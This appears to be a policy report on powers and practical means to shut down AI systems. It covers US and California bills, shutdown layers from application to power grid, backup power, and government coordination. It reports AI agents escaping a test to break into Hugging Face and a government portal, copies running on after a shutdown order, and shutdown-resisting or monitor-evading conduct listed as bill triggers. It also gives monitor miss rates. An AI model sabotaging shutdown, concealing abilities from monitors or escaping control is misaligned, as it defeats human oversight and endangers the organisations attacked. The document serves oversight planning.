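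Export controls would also have been little help a month later, because a ban on foreign access would not have stopped OpenAI's American staff from running the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Lutnick's letter worked as a shutdown order only because Fable 5 was a public product on Anthropic's servers and Anthropic obeyed at once.

### The argument that a licensing system resulted

In a licensing system, a developer needs government permission to release a model. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company did not want such vetting to become the "long-term default", according to RANE (2026). On 8 July the press reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

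In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published by the legal website Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner had made this argument in August in the Center for American Progress article. No single step created the system, but after the order against Anthropic, a company could hardly treat a government request as voluntary.

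Commentators with very different politics agree that the administration's approach amounts to mandatory approval. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June executive order as involuntary preapproval in practice. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Fortune (2026) that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

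Kessler gave the strongest evidence when he told the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models, and that companies tempted to ignore the executive order's process now know it. Even after Commerce lifted its controls, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on which partners could use Mythos 5.

The administration argues that no law obliges a developer to submit a model. Companies with closed models can submit them voluntarily, and the framework expressly excludes open models once they are public, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Anthropic had also released Fable 5 without a licence. The administration is right about the law, but this does not answer Conner's argument about what happens to a company that declines. "De facto licensing" fairly describes the situation of Anthropic and OpenAI in the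 summer of 2026, though two companies' experience over a few weeks is thin evidence about other developers.

The informal system also lacks protections that a licensing law would normally include, such as published criteria, a decision deadline and a right of appeal. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration finished the framework in early August and did not plan to publish it. In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

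Conner warns that a president could use secret approvals to favour a company his family had invested in, or to give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but under a secret framework outsiders would probably not find out. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and wants Congress to write that power into law, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic also supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases, and members of Congress have since introduced bills to create one.

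## Shutdown powers proposed in California and Congress

As of 8 December 2026, Congress had one detailed bill that would create a power to shut down AI systems. California had a set of expert recommendations and a bill introduced the day before. Until a bill passes, a governor who wanted to stop a model would have to use the laws that states use for wildfires and epidemics.

### The federal AI Kill Switch Act

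In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill that would give the Secretary of Homeland Security shutdown powers. Lieu argues that the June order against Anthropic's models showed the need for the bill, because the federal government had "no graduated options" and had to improvise with a trade instrument.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The power would apply once the secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

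- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

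*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes a power over systems that can cause "catastrophic harm". The bill does not use that phrase, and three of its four triggers require no harm. The fourth sets a harm threshold well below the one for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53.

The fourth trigger is very broad, because it can apply even when the operator can still stop the system. One of the bill's examples is a system that changes safety restrictions without authorisation. A coding agent that deletes a customer's database against instructions could arguably qualify. The main limit on the secretary's power is that the order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident.

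In another respect, the trigger is too narrow. None of the four kinds of event counts if it happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing", so the exemption might cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. The government could argue that the agents had left the controlled environment in which red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place. OpenAI could respond that its test was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The drafters could not have had the break-in in mind, because the text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced it. They could now limit the exemption to events whose effects stay inside the test.

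#### Who would receive an order, and what they would have to do

The bill covers systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. An order could go only to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale would be exempt, however dangerous its prototype. OpenAI earns enough from its public models to meet the revenue threshold, but its lawyers could argue that the bill doesn't cover a prototype the company doesn't offer to others.

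The department would have 90 days from enactment to make rules requiring companies to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. It would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. Because the department would only have to consider these milder options, companies might never have to build them.

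A company that received an order would have to preserve the model weights and operating data, warn its users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check this, for example by inspecting the site. The duty to preserve weights and data would be useful for keeping evidence, though it would start only with the order.

Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident. That deadline is odd for an emergency law, because the secretary could order a shutdown within hours but might not hear of the incident for two weeks.

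An order would have no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill would not stop that court from pausing the order while it hears the case.

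A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue from the technology. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress but would have no deadline for doing so.

The bill, H.R. 9917, was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It has not become law and will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu will chair the House Democrats' caucus in the next Congress and wants the powers passed before that Congress begins, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He is also preparing another AI safety bill, Saxena (2026) reports in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*.

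### California's order, recommendations and bills

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that included a kill switch, but he revived the idea by executive order on 18 September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order directed the state's Government Operations Agency to consult the Office of Emergency Services, convene experts and recommend changes to the law within two months (China Daily, 2026, *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models*). It did not give anyone the power to order a shutdown.

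The agency met the deadline. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations of 18 November, which four outside experts advised on. Developers would have to prepare shutdown procedures for their models and have those procedures verified. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown, which a court could review only afterwards. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) adds that the report describes several layers of intervention instead of a single switch, and would cut the deadline for most incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours.

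Accounts differ on what would trigger the power. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), it would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that goes awry. Saxena (2026), in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, describes an imminent danger that the developer "cannot or will not contain". The wider wording is better because it also covers a developer that is willing to contain the danger but fails. OpenAI cooperated in July but still took ten days to find every running copy of its model.

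Under either version, the state could take over only as a last resort, and would first have to establish that the developer had failed or was bound to fail. That protects companies from a hasty order, but it could also delay the state's response by hours while a developer insists that the next fix will work.

On 7 December Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the State Assembly, introduced AB 1, a bill with a wider power. The bill, described in her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), would let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a developer disclose information about one. These could include orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*.

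AB 1 would correct several faults in the existing law. It would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like those of summer 2026. Developers would have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and the largest developers would have state-assigned evaluators on site. A developer would count as large if it spent over $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Because the test would be spending rather than revenue, a laboratory without customers could still count as large.

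Lawmakers introduced other AI bills the same day. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would ensure there are emergency shutdown plans and impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. SB 27, by State Senator Josh Becker, would let the Office of Emergency Services limit the computing power that developers devote to frontier research. According to Newsweek, the office could also delay developers' internal use of models that automate AI research.

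*All Initiatives*, from the Legislative Analyst's Office, describes a proposed ballot measure that would create a state commission with the power to certify frontier companies, delay some expansions of their models' abilities, and issue emergency orders against "imminent catastrophic harm".

### Proposals to act before an emergency

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a federal proposal that circulated the same week as California's recommendations, would give federal agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as they already do for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check the safeguards.

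Such a scale would save time in an emergency, as would the capability thresholds that Zhang and colleagues proposed for China. Officials would still need separate authority to give an order.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would let the government act earlier still. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he outlined a law that would allow the government to block risky training. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a laboratory uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

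A power to block training could prevent a dangerous model from being created, which is easier than finding every copy later. But evidence to justify using the power would be hard to get, because officials would have to predict what a half-trained model will be able to do, and the company would know far more about the model than they would.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He meant that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Anthropic does have an interest in the plan, since it can pay for evaluators more easily than a start-up can. It would also gain from a statutory process after its experience in June.

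The strength of the objection depends on the thresholds. A rule that applied to every developer would protect the leading companies, but one limited to companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training would exempt most start-ups. The waiting period would also hurt the leading company most, and that might be Anthropic.

### What governors and legislatures can do now

The California Emergency Services Act lets the governor proclaim a state of emergency when conditions put people or property in extreme peril. The Act names cyberterrorism as a possible cause, along with fires, floods and epidemics. The governor can then use all of the state's regulatory power in the affected area and commandeer private property, for which the state must pay. Governor Newsom used the Act in March 2020 to order Californians to stay at home during the Covid pandemic, a more sweeping order than telling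 a data centre to switch off some machines.

The Act has disadvantages for an AI incident. It doesn't require companies to install a shutdown mechanism or practise using one. Disobeying an order is a misdemeanour with a maximum penalty of a $1,000 fine and six months in jail, and the fine is trivial for a large developer. A model that has done nothing yet might not count as an extreme peril. An emergency lasts until the governor or the legislature ends it, and California's Covid emergency lasted almost three years.

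Texas and New York have similar laws, and both include cyber events in their definitions of a disaster. A Texas declaration lapses after 30 days unless the governor renews it. Courts don't always accept broad readings of such laws. In October 2020 Michigan's supreme court struck down the statute behind many of the governor's Covid orders because the legislature had given the governor too much power. A governor who used a general disaster law against an AI company could expect a similar challenge.

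An attorney general can also ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, for example by claiming a public nuisance, as California already does against OpenAI. A judge can grant one within a day in an urgent case. With this route, a court rules before the shutdown, but the state has to produce evidence immediately.

State legislatures can end a governor's emergency or write a better power into law, but rarely as fast as an incident unfolds. On 23 November Newsom asked lawmakers to pass his proposals within 30 days, according to Saxena. California's constitution bars any action on a new bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of the house vote to waive the wait. For AB 1 that day is 7 January, three days after Newsom leaves office. The bill would also need a two-thirds vote to take effect immediately. If it passed by a simple majority in spring 2027, it would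 normally take effect on 1 January 2028.

The table compares the main options.

| | Federal AI Kill Switch Act | California recommendations | California AB 1 | California emergency law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage on 8 December 2026 | Bill introduced in the House | Advice to lawmakers | Bill introduced on 7 December | In force |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent danger that the developer cannot or will not contain | Critical safety incident, with a wider definition than today's | Extreme peril to people or property |
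| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | The state | Office of Emergency Services | Governor |
| Target | Large company that offers the system to others | Developer | Frontier developer | Almost anyone in the affected area |
| Duration | No limit | For lawmakers to settle | No limit in the sponsor's summary | Until the governor or legislature ends the emergency |
| Court's role | Federal appeals court, on a petition within 60 days | After the order; details for lawmakers to settle | Ordinary challenge in state court | Ordinary challenge in court |
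| Required preparation | Ability to suspend accounts, stop the model and shut it down | Verified shutdown procedures | Risk assessments; evaluators at large developers | None |

### A suspected attack on a power grid

Suppose a developer in San Francisco hosts a model in data centres in California, Texas and Virginia. An electricity company in Ohio finds intruders in its control network, but the power is still on. The intruders' code resembles the model's output, and investigators think there is about a 30% chance that a few dozen of the developer's customer accounts are using the model to plan the attack.

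Under the federal bill, the secretary would first have to determine that a covered incident has occurred. Nobody has died and losses have not reached $100 million, but the incident might count as loss of control. The bill's examples of that include a model "behaving contrary to the instruction" of its developer in a context relating to critical infrastructure, which may apply if users have tricked the model into helping. But with only a 30% chance that this has happened, the secretary cannot honestly determine that it has. The secretary could subpoena the accounts' records, which might settle the matter in time.

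The bill sets no standard of proof, so a less careful secretary could make the determination anyway. The order would then apply to the model in all three states, and it could be as narrow as suspending the suspected accounts. If the secretary ordered a full shutdown and the company took all of its 48 hours to object, the company might wait a week for the department's answer.

California's November recommendations are better suited to this uncertainty, because an imminent danger can exist before anyone has proved its cause. The state would first ask the developer to contain the threat, and could act if the developer refused because it thought the evidence was too weak. If the developer instead blocked the accounts within an hour, the state would have no reason to shut the model down.

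AB 1 might offer the most useful first step, an order to disclose information. With the account logs, investigators could raise or lower their 30% estimate the same day. Whether they could use such an order depends largely on whether the final definition of a critical safety incident includes suspected misuse. If the definition includes only models that have escaped control, it would not cover criminals using a model that follows their instructions.

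Ohio's governor could use the state's emergency law to protect the grid, for example by having the electricity company disconnect remote access, but could do little about a developer in San Francisco. California's governor could reach the developer but would have to show extreme peril in California. Neither SB 27 nor Amodei's power to block training would help, since the model is already trained and serving customers.

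At this level of suspicion, the sensible response is to suspend the accounts and demand the logs. The federal bill could allow this with a small change. A credible risk of a covered incident would be enough for an information demand or a narrow restriction. The secretary would still have to find that an incident had occurred before ordering a full shutdown.

### Conflicting orders

In this example, the federal government might order the developer to suspend the accounts while California ordered it to suspend the whole model. The developer could obey both by following the stricter order. It could not obey both if federal agencies were using the model to defend the grid and ordered the developer to keep the model running. The two governments' requirements could also conflict over evidence, because the federal bill would require the company to preserve its operating data, and an immediate state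 shutdown might erase some of it.

States could also disagree. California might want the model off everywhere, while Texas might want it left on because its power companies use it to look for intruders. A California order to stop machines in Texas would raise constitutional objections, but an order limited to machines in California might only move the work to the other two states.

A valid federal order overrides a conflicting state order. But the federal bill has no clause on state shutdown powers, so a court would have to decide whether a mild federal order rules out a harsher state one. The company would have to guess how the court would rule while the attack was still under way, and could face penalties if it guessed wrong. Congress could avoid this by specifying that a state order stands until a federal order on the same incident replaces it.

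Other federal drafts would settle the conflict by removing the states' powers. In June a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September draft from Senate negotiators would also override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models. If Congress overrode AB 1 without creating a federal power, officials would again have to improvise with laws written for other purposes.

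Saxena reports that Lieu instead wants federal AI rules to work like HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law, which sets a national minimum and generally leaves stricter state rules in place. California could then keep a shutdown power stronger than the federal one, but companies would still need to know which order to follow when state and federal orders conflict.

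## Carrying out a shutdown

A shutdown order takes effect only when someone with access to the right machines carries it out, and that person often doesn't work for the company that built the model. In *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) list what officials have to find out first: where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

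### From the application to the power supply

Officials can intervene at many levels, and the action at each can be narrow or broad. For example, a network company can block one address or cut the connections between many. The table lists narrow and broad actions at six levels. The times are rough estimates, counted from when the right person has a valid order and is willing to obey it.

| Layer | Who can act | Narrowest action | Broadest action, and what else stops | Time |
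|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The operator | End one request or one agent | Take the product offline for all its users | Seconds to minutes |
| Developer's service | The developer | Close one customer's account | Withdraw the model from every customer | Minutes for an account, hours for a model |
| Cloud account | The cloud company | Suspend one rented computer | Close the account, including the customer's unrelated websites and databases | Minutes to hours |
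| Chips | The data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole cluster and every job on it | Minutes to hours |
| Data centre | The data-centre operator | Switch off one customer's machines | Close the building to all its customers | Minutes to hours |
| Electricity supply | The power company | Cut the supply to one site | Cut off everyone on the same line | Minutes, but backup power can keep the computers running |

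Feldgoise and colleagues expect a narrow measure to be enough against a criminal who uses a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once and more coordination.

Suppose a delivery company runs an agent on a model that the developer hosts, and the agent starts breaking into other companies' booking systems. The delivery company is best placed to act because it can stop that agent without shutting down anything else. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a tool for this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account, and that the tool then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but customers should test that claim before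 they rely on it.

If nobody at the delivery company answers the phone, the developer can close the company's account, which cuts the agent off from the model. The developer is also better placed to act when many customers have the same fault. As Goryachev notes, a company that runs agents on somebody else's model can stop only its own use of it. Stopping a fault that affects 500 customers would therefore take 500 separate shutdowns, or one by the developer.

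Developers can withdraw a hosted model quickly. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide on the day it received the Commerce Department's letter, and adakonig's *The Wrong Lever* reports that the department had given it 90 minutes. OpenAI has since set itself a shorter limit. When its monitoring raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 19 July the company took five and a half hours to begin stopping its test, five hours longer than the new rule would have allowed.

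OpenAI wants severe alarms to eventually trigger a shutdown automatically, as they do in refineries and chemical plants. But a pressure gauge is easier to trust than a judgement about what an AI agent is doing. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time, so an automatic switch connected to it would never have triggered a shutdown for half the attacks. These figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and the monitoring may have improved since.

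Closing the agent's access to the model does not stop ordinary programs that the agent has already started on rented computers. The cloud company can suspend those programs, but it often can't tell which of a customer's programs the agent started. If it suspends the whole account, the delivery company's parcel tracking goes down too.

A data-centre operator can disconnect individual chips if it knows which ones the agent is using. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. Versions of this technology exist, but they would need better protection against tampering, and every country with access to such chips would have to cooperate. The speed of a shutdown would depend on how long each licence lasted. If licences lasted 30 days and the government stopped renewing them, a chip would run for another 15 days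 on average. With one-day licences the average would fall to 12 hours, but a fault that prevented renewals for a day would shut down every licensed chip.

Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) objected that chip buyers at home and abroad would worry that Washington could shut down their computers unilaterally. Foreign customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June now have more reason to worry. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a milder control, a limit on the connections between chips, which could prevent thousands of chips from training one large model together while smaller jobs continued.

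### The Brown University study

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines the last layer, the electricity supply. The white paper, which Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published on 28 October, covers only facilities in the United States. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to an escaped AI system fast enough.

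The study describes a ladder of six responses, each with a reason why it might fail:

1. The developer or operator monitors the system. Staff may not notice that anything is wrong.
2. The developer or cloud company disconnects the system from the network and cancels its credentials. The system may have accounts that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may be running on computers it doesn't control.
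4. The data-centre operator shuts down the site. The operator may be unwilling or impossible to reach, and a court order takes time.
5. The authorities make network companies cut the site off. They would have to reach every company that connects it to the internet, under laws that are untested or unsuitable.
6. The power company or grid operator cuts the electricity. Backup power may keep the site running, or the system may have access to computers abroad.

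Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly response. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want it in a middling case, where a moderately dangerous system is running on machines they can identify. If an AI system threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Cutting the power probably wouldn't work if an agent could re-establish itself elsewhere faster than officials could detect it and issue an order.

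In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model from a frontier developer and uses it to build an agent for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the agent in a colocation centre, a building where many companies rent space for computers. The licence gives the developer no control over the finished agent. Over several weeks, the agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments, while the firm's monitoring detects nothing.

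The study finds five problems that could undermine an order to cut the power, including difficulty physically locating the system, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. The system may be hard to locate because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than training sites.

Colgan and colleagues also find that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. This is slightly unfair to the federal AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large companies to build the means to stop their models. But in the study's own example, the bill would not require anyone able to stop the agent to obey an order to do so. The mid-sized firm would probably fall below the bill's revenue threshold, the developer would qualify but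 couldn't stop the agent, and the colocation centre only rents out space.

### Backup power

Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running when the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power did so. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and a dozen other states, describes three such events in the area served by the utility Dominion. The largest was on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a high-voltage line out of service. Data centres using about 3,800 megawatts, almost 4% of demand on PJM's grid, disconnected themselves and switched to backup generation. Data centres using about 1,500 megawatts had done the same on 10 July 2024, and again on 17 February 2025.

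After the 2024 event, the data centres' owners confirmed that they had moved their load to backup systems, according to the *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Power Magazine reported that most of that load stayed off the grid for hours because equipment inside the data centres typically kept it on backup until somebody reconnected it by hand.

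To a grid operator, an event like this could look the same as a successful shutdown, because demand drops and stays down while the computers keep running. An official who has ordered a power cut therefore needs evidence from inside the building, or from the network, that the AI system has stopped.

During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department asked data centres on the East Coast to switch from the grid to their backup generators, to free up power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The request made sense only because the generators would keep the computers running.

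Some future data centres will hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) counts 59, totalling about 90 gigawatts, that plan to generate power on site with gas turbines, generators or fuel cells. Local opposition and doubts about reliability may stop some of them. At those that open, an order to cut power would have to go to whoever runs the on-site power plant.

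Disconnecting several large sites at once could also damage the grid. When data centres disconnected in July, voltage rose and caused more of them to disconnect. PJM, the grid operator, had no warning but restored the balance within nine minutes, without serious effects on reliability. Officials should tell the grid operator before a planned shutdown so that it can disconnect the sites in stages and reduce generation to match.

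### The law on cutting power

A power company asked to cut off a data centre may have no clear right to do it. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that American grid rules weren't written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or for computers in one building causing an emergency thousands of miles away. A company that cut off a paying customer without clear authority could expect a lawsuit.

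The nearest federal power is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which covers wars and emergencies. Its main purpose is to keep electricity flowing, and the Energy Department has used it to keep old power plants open. *Judges Rule Trump Can't Just Make Up An Emergency to Keep Coal* (McKay, 2026) describes a series of six 90-day orders for one coal plant in Michigan. On 11 September a federal appeals court ruled against the department. *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) quotes the judges as writing that the department's reading of "emergency" invited "frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute". If the department can't apply the word to a doubtful power shortage, it would struggle to use the same section against a data centre whose computers were attacking hospitals.

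Another federal provision, from 2015, allows the energy secretary to issue orders without a hearing once the president has identified a grid security emergency. Those orders must protect the grid's reliability, so they might be available against an AI system attacking power stations, but not against one attacking banks.

State emergency laws are another possibility. California's governor could commandeer private property after proclaiming an emergency, so Colgan and colleagues' conclusion may be slightly too strong. But these laws are untested against a data centre, and a power company's lawyers might want a court to rule first.

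According to the study, going to court is the realistic option if private companies won't act voluntarily. A court order should name the data centre's operator as well as the power company, because the operator can switch off the generators.

New grid standards are unlikely to help officials carry out a shutdown order. Data centres are not yet subject to NERC's reliability standards, and on 16 July federal regulators told NERC to submit the first ones for them by the end of 2026. Standards expected in 2027 should require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances. Those rules are meant to stop sites from leaving the grid too easily, while officials with a shutdown order need to get a site off it.

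### Foreign computers, open weights and essential services

A model can run in one country on chips designed in a second, for a customer in a third. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a report that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech trained AI systems remotely on about 2,300 advanced American chips in an Indonesian data centre. If one of those systems got out of control, Indonesia could order the data centre to stop it, but an American official would have to persuade Indonesia to act.

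The United States can still do more abroad than most countries. According to Lawfare, the US government can use sanctions or export controls to cut a foreign system off from the access or updates it needs. These measures work against a service that depends on an American company, but much less well against a copy that runs by itself.

Open-weight models are even harder to shut down, because no one can switch off every copy. A government can tell websites to stop offering the model and cloud companies to stop running it. Suppose 10,000 people have copies and the order stops 99% of them. The remaining 100 copies may be enough for a criminal gang, so the order would do little against misuse. Officials would then do better to put their effort into warning likely victims and fixing the flaws that the gang could exploit. If the problem is instead a fault that harms users of every copy, the order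 would prevent almost all of the harm.

A shutdown order can also disrupt essential services. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that interruptions in data centres can put vital national functions at risk. In June the US Justice Department intervened on the side of the AI company xAI in a lawsuit over gas turbines at one of its data centres. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the Defense Department called the site critical to national security and revealed that the military had used xAI's Grok model to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war. A civilian official who ordered that data centre to close could expect strong opposition from inside the government.

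Most dependence on AI models is less visible. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* notes that the June order cut British users off from Anthropic's newest models without warning. Officials can't weigh that kind of harm unless they know which hospitals, banks and power companies use a model. The developer may not know either, if other companies build its model into their own products. A simple register of essential services and the models they depend on would help, and so would a rule that shutdown orders be narrowed where possible to spare those services.

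### Preparing for an order

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance will replace it. The advice followed several incidents with AI agents. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that in July, researchers in a government-backed safety assessment found 19 cases across ten test runs in which agents took actions involving real people or organisations. The worst was a failed attack on an open-source software project.

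The NCSC says organisations should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" on an agent immediately. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* explains that this may take more than stopping the agent's program. The organisation should also be able to restrict network access quickly and cut the connection between its agents and the model. For higher-risk uses, it should name the people responsible for the agents. Each agent should have its own identity and, where possible, short-lived credentials, and nobody should be able to alter the logs.

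Two less obvious recommendations would have helped during the Hugging Face break-in. One is to make agents easy for outsiders to trace, for example through their internet addresses. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it, so it had nobody to call. The other is to run new agents during office hours at first, when more staff are watching. Part of the July attack took place over a weekend.

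Governments also need named contacts at the developers, cloud companies and data centres that would carry out an order. Each contact should be able to stop machines personally and have a deputy for nights and holidays. Keeping the list current takes little time. If an official made a ten-minute test call to each of 300 companies every three months, the calls would take 200 hours a year, or about five weeks of one person's time.

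The person who receives a shutdown order also has to know that it is genuine. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes mandatory switches on cybersecurity grounds. This concern is fair because attackers could try to use any switch that officials can use. An order could carry a digital signature, and the recipient could confirm it by calling a number agreed in advance. Two officials might have to approve closing a data centre, while one would be enough to pause a single account, where a false order would do less damage. These checks should not depend on the system the order is meant to stop.

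Sobel's amendment in Britain would have required data centres to hold drills. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that developers also practise their emergency procedures regularly. Officials need practice too. In a separate RAND exercise, which bedwards summarises in *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12*, officials struggled to work out how to shut down compromised networks, keep essential services running or communicate securely. A realistic drill would begin with an unannounced call at night and end when somebody outside the company had confirmed that the test system was off, because copies of a model can keep running after a shutdown command, as they did at OpenAI in July.

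Users of a model need a fallback in case it is shut down. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre had already told organisations in May to understand which outside models and tools they depend on. A backup model should come from a different developer and run in a different data centre, because a shutdown order could close the first developer's service or the data centre it uses. For a hospital that uses AI to sort X-rays, the safest fallback is probably staff who can still sort them by hand, more slowly and with the urgent cases first. They will need to practise this while the AI is working.

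A company can undo a shutdown by restarting too soon, as OpenAI did with its tests in early July. Before a restart, the company should replace every credential the system could have reached, go back to a version from before the incident, and have an outsider check the repair. It can then admit a small group of users and watch whether the fault returns. Hospitals will want to be in that group, but a second failure would do the most harm there, so they should keep their fallback running until the repair has held for some time. Large data centres should also reconnect to the grid in stages, because suddenly adding thousands of megawatts of demand could disturb the grid as much as suddenly losing it.

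## Coordinating the response within and between governments

A drill can show that a company is able to switch off its system, but somebody in government still has to order it to. One department may understand the model while another runs the hospitals under attack. A minister holds the legal power, and an intelligence agency may have the only evidence of who is responsible. Before an incident, they need to settle five things:

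- which department leads, and who takes charge if that is unclear
- whom a company or a foreign government can call at any hour
- which technical staff can judge whether a company's account is right
- who may see secret information, including the company's own secrets
- when a more senior level takes over

Contacts look like the easiest item on the list, yet OpenAI reported its agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal to a general public inbox.

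### Britain's crisis manual

The UK's central government handles emergencies under its general manual, *The Amber Book* (2025). The manual applies to any event that "causes or may cause serious damage" to human welfare, the environment or national security, so an AI incident can qualify before it has hurt anyone. The response has three tiers.

| Tier | Who leads | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Emergency services, councils and health bodies | Few sectors affected, with little disruption outside the area |
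| Lead department | The department responsible for that risk | Several sectors affected or one hit severely, and local responders need help |
| COBR | The Cabinet Office, with ministers deciding together | National or cascading effects, an event unlike those in the plans, or one beyond the lead department's powers |

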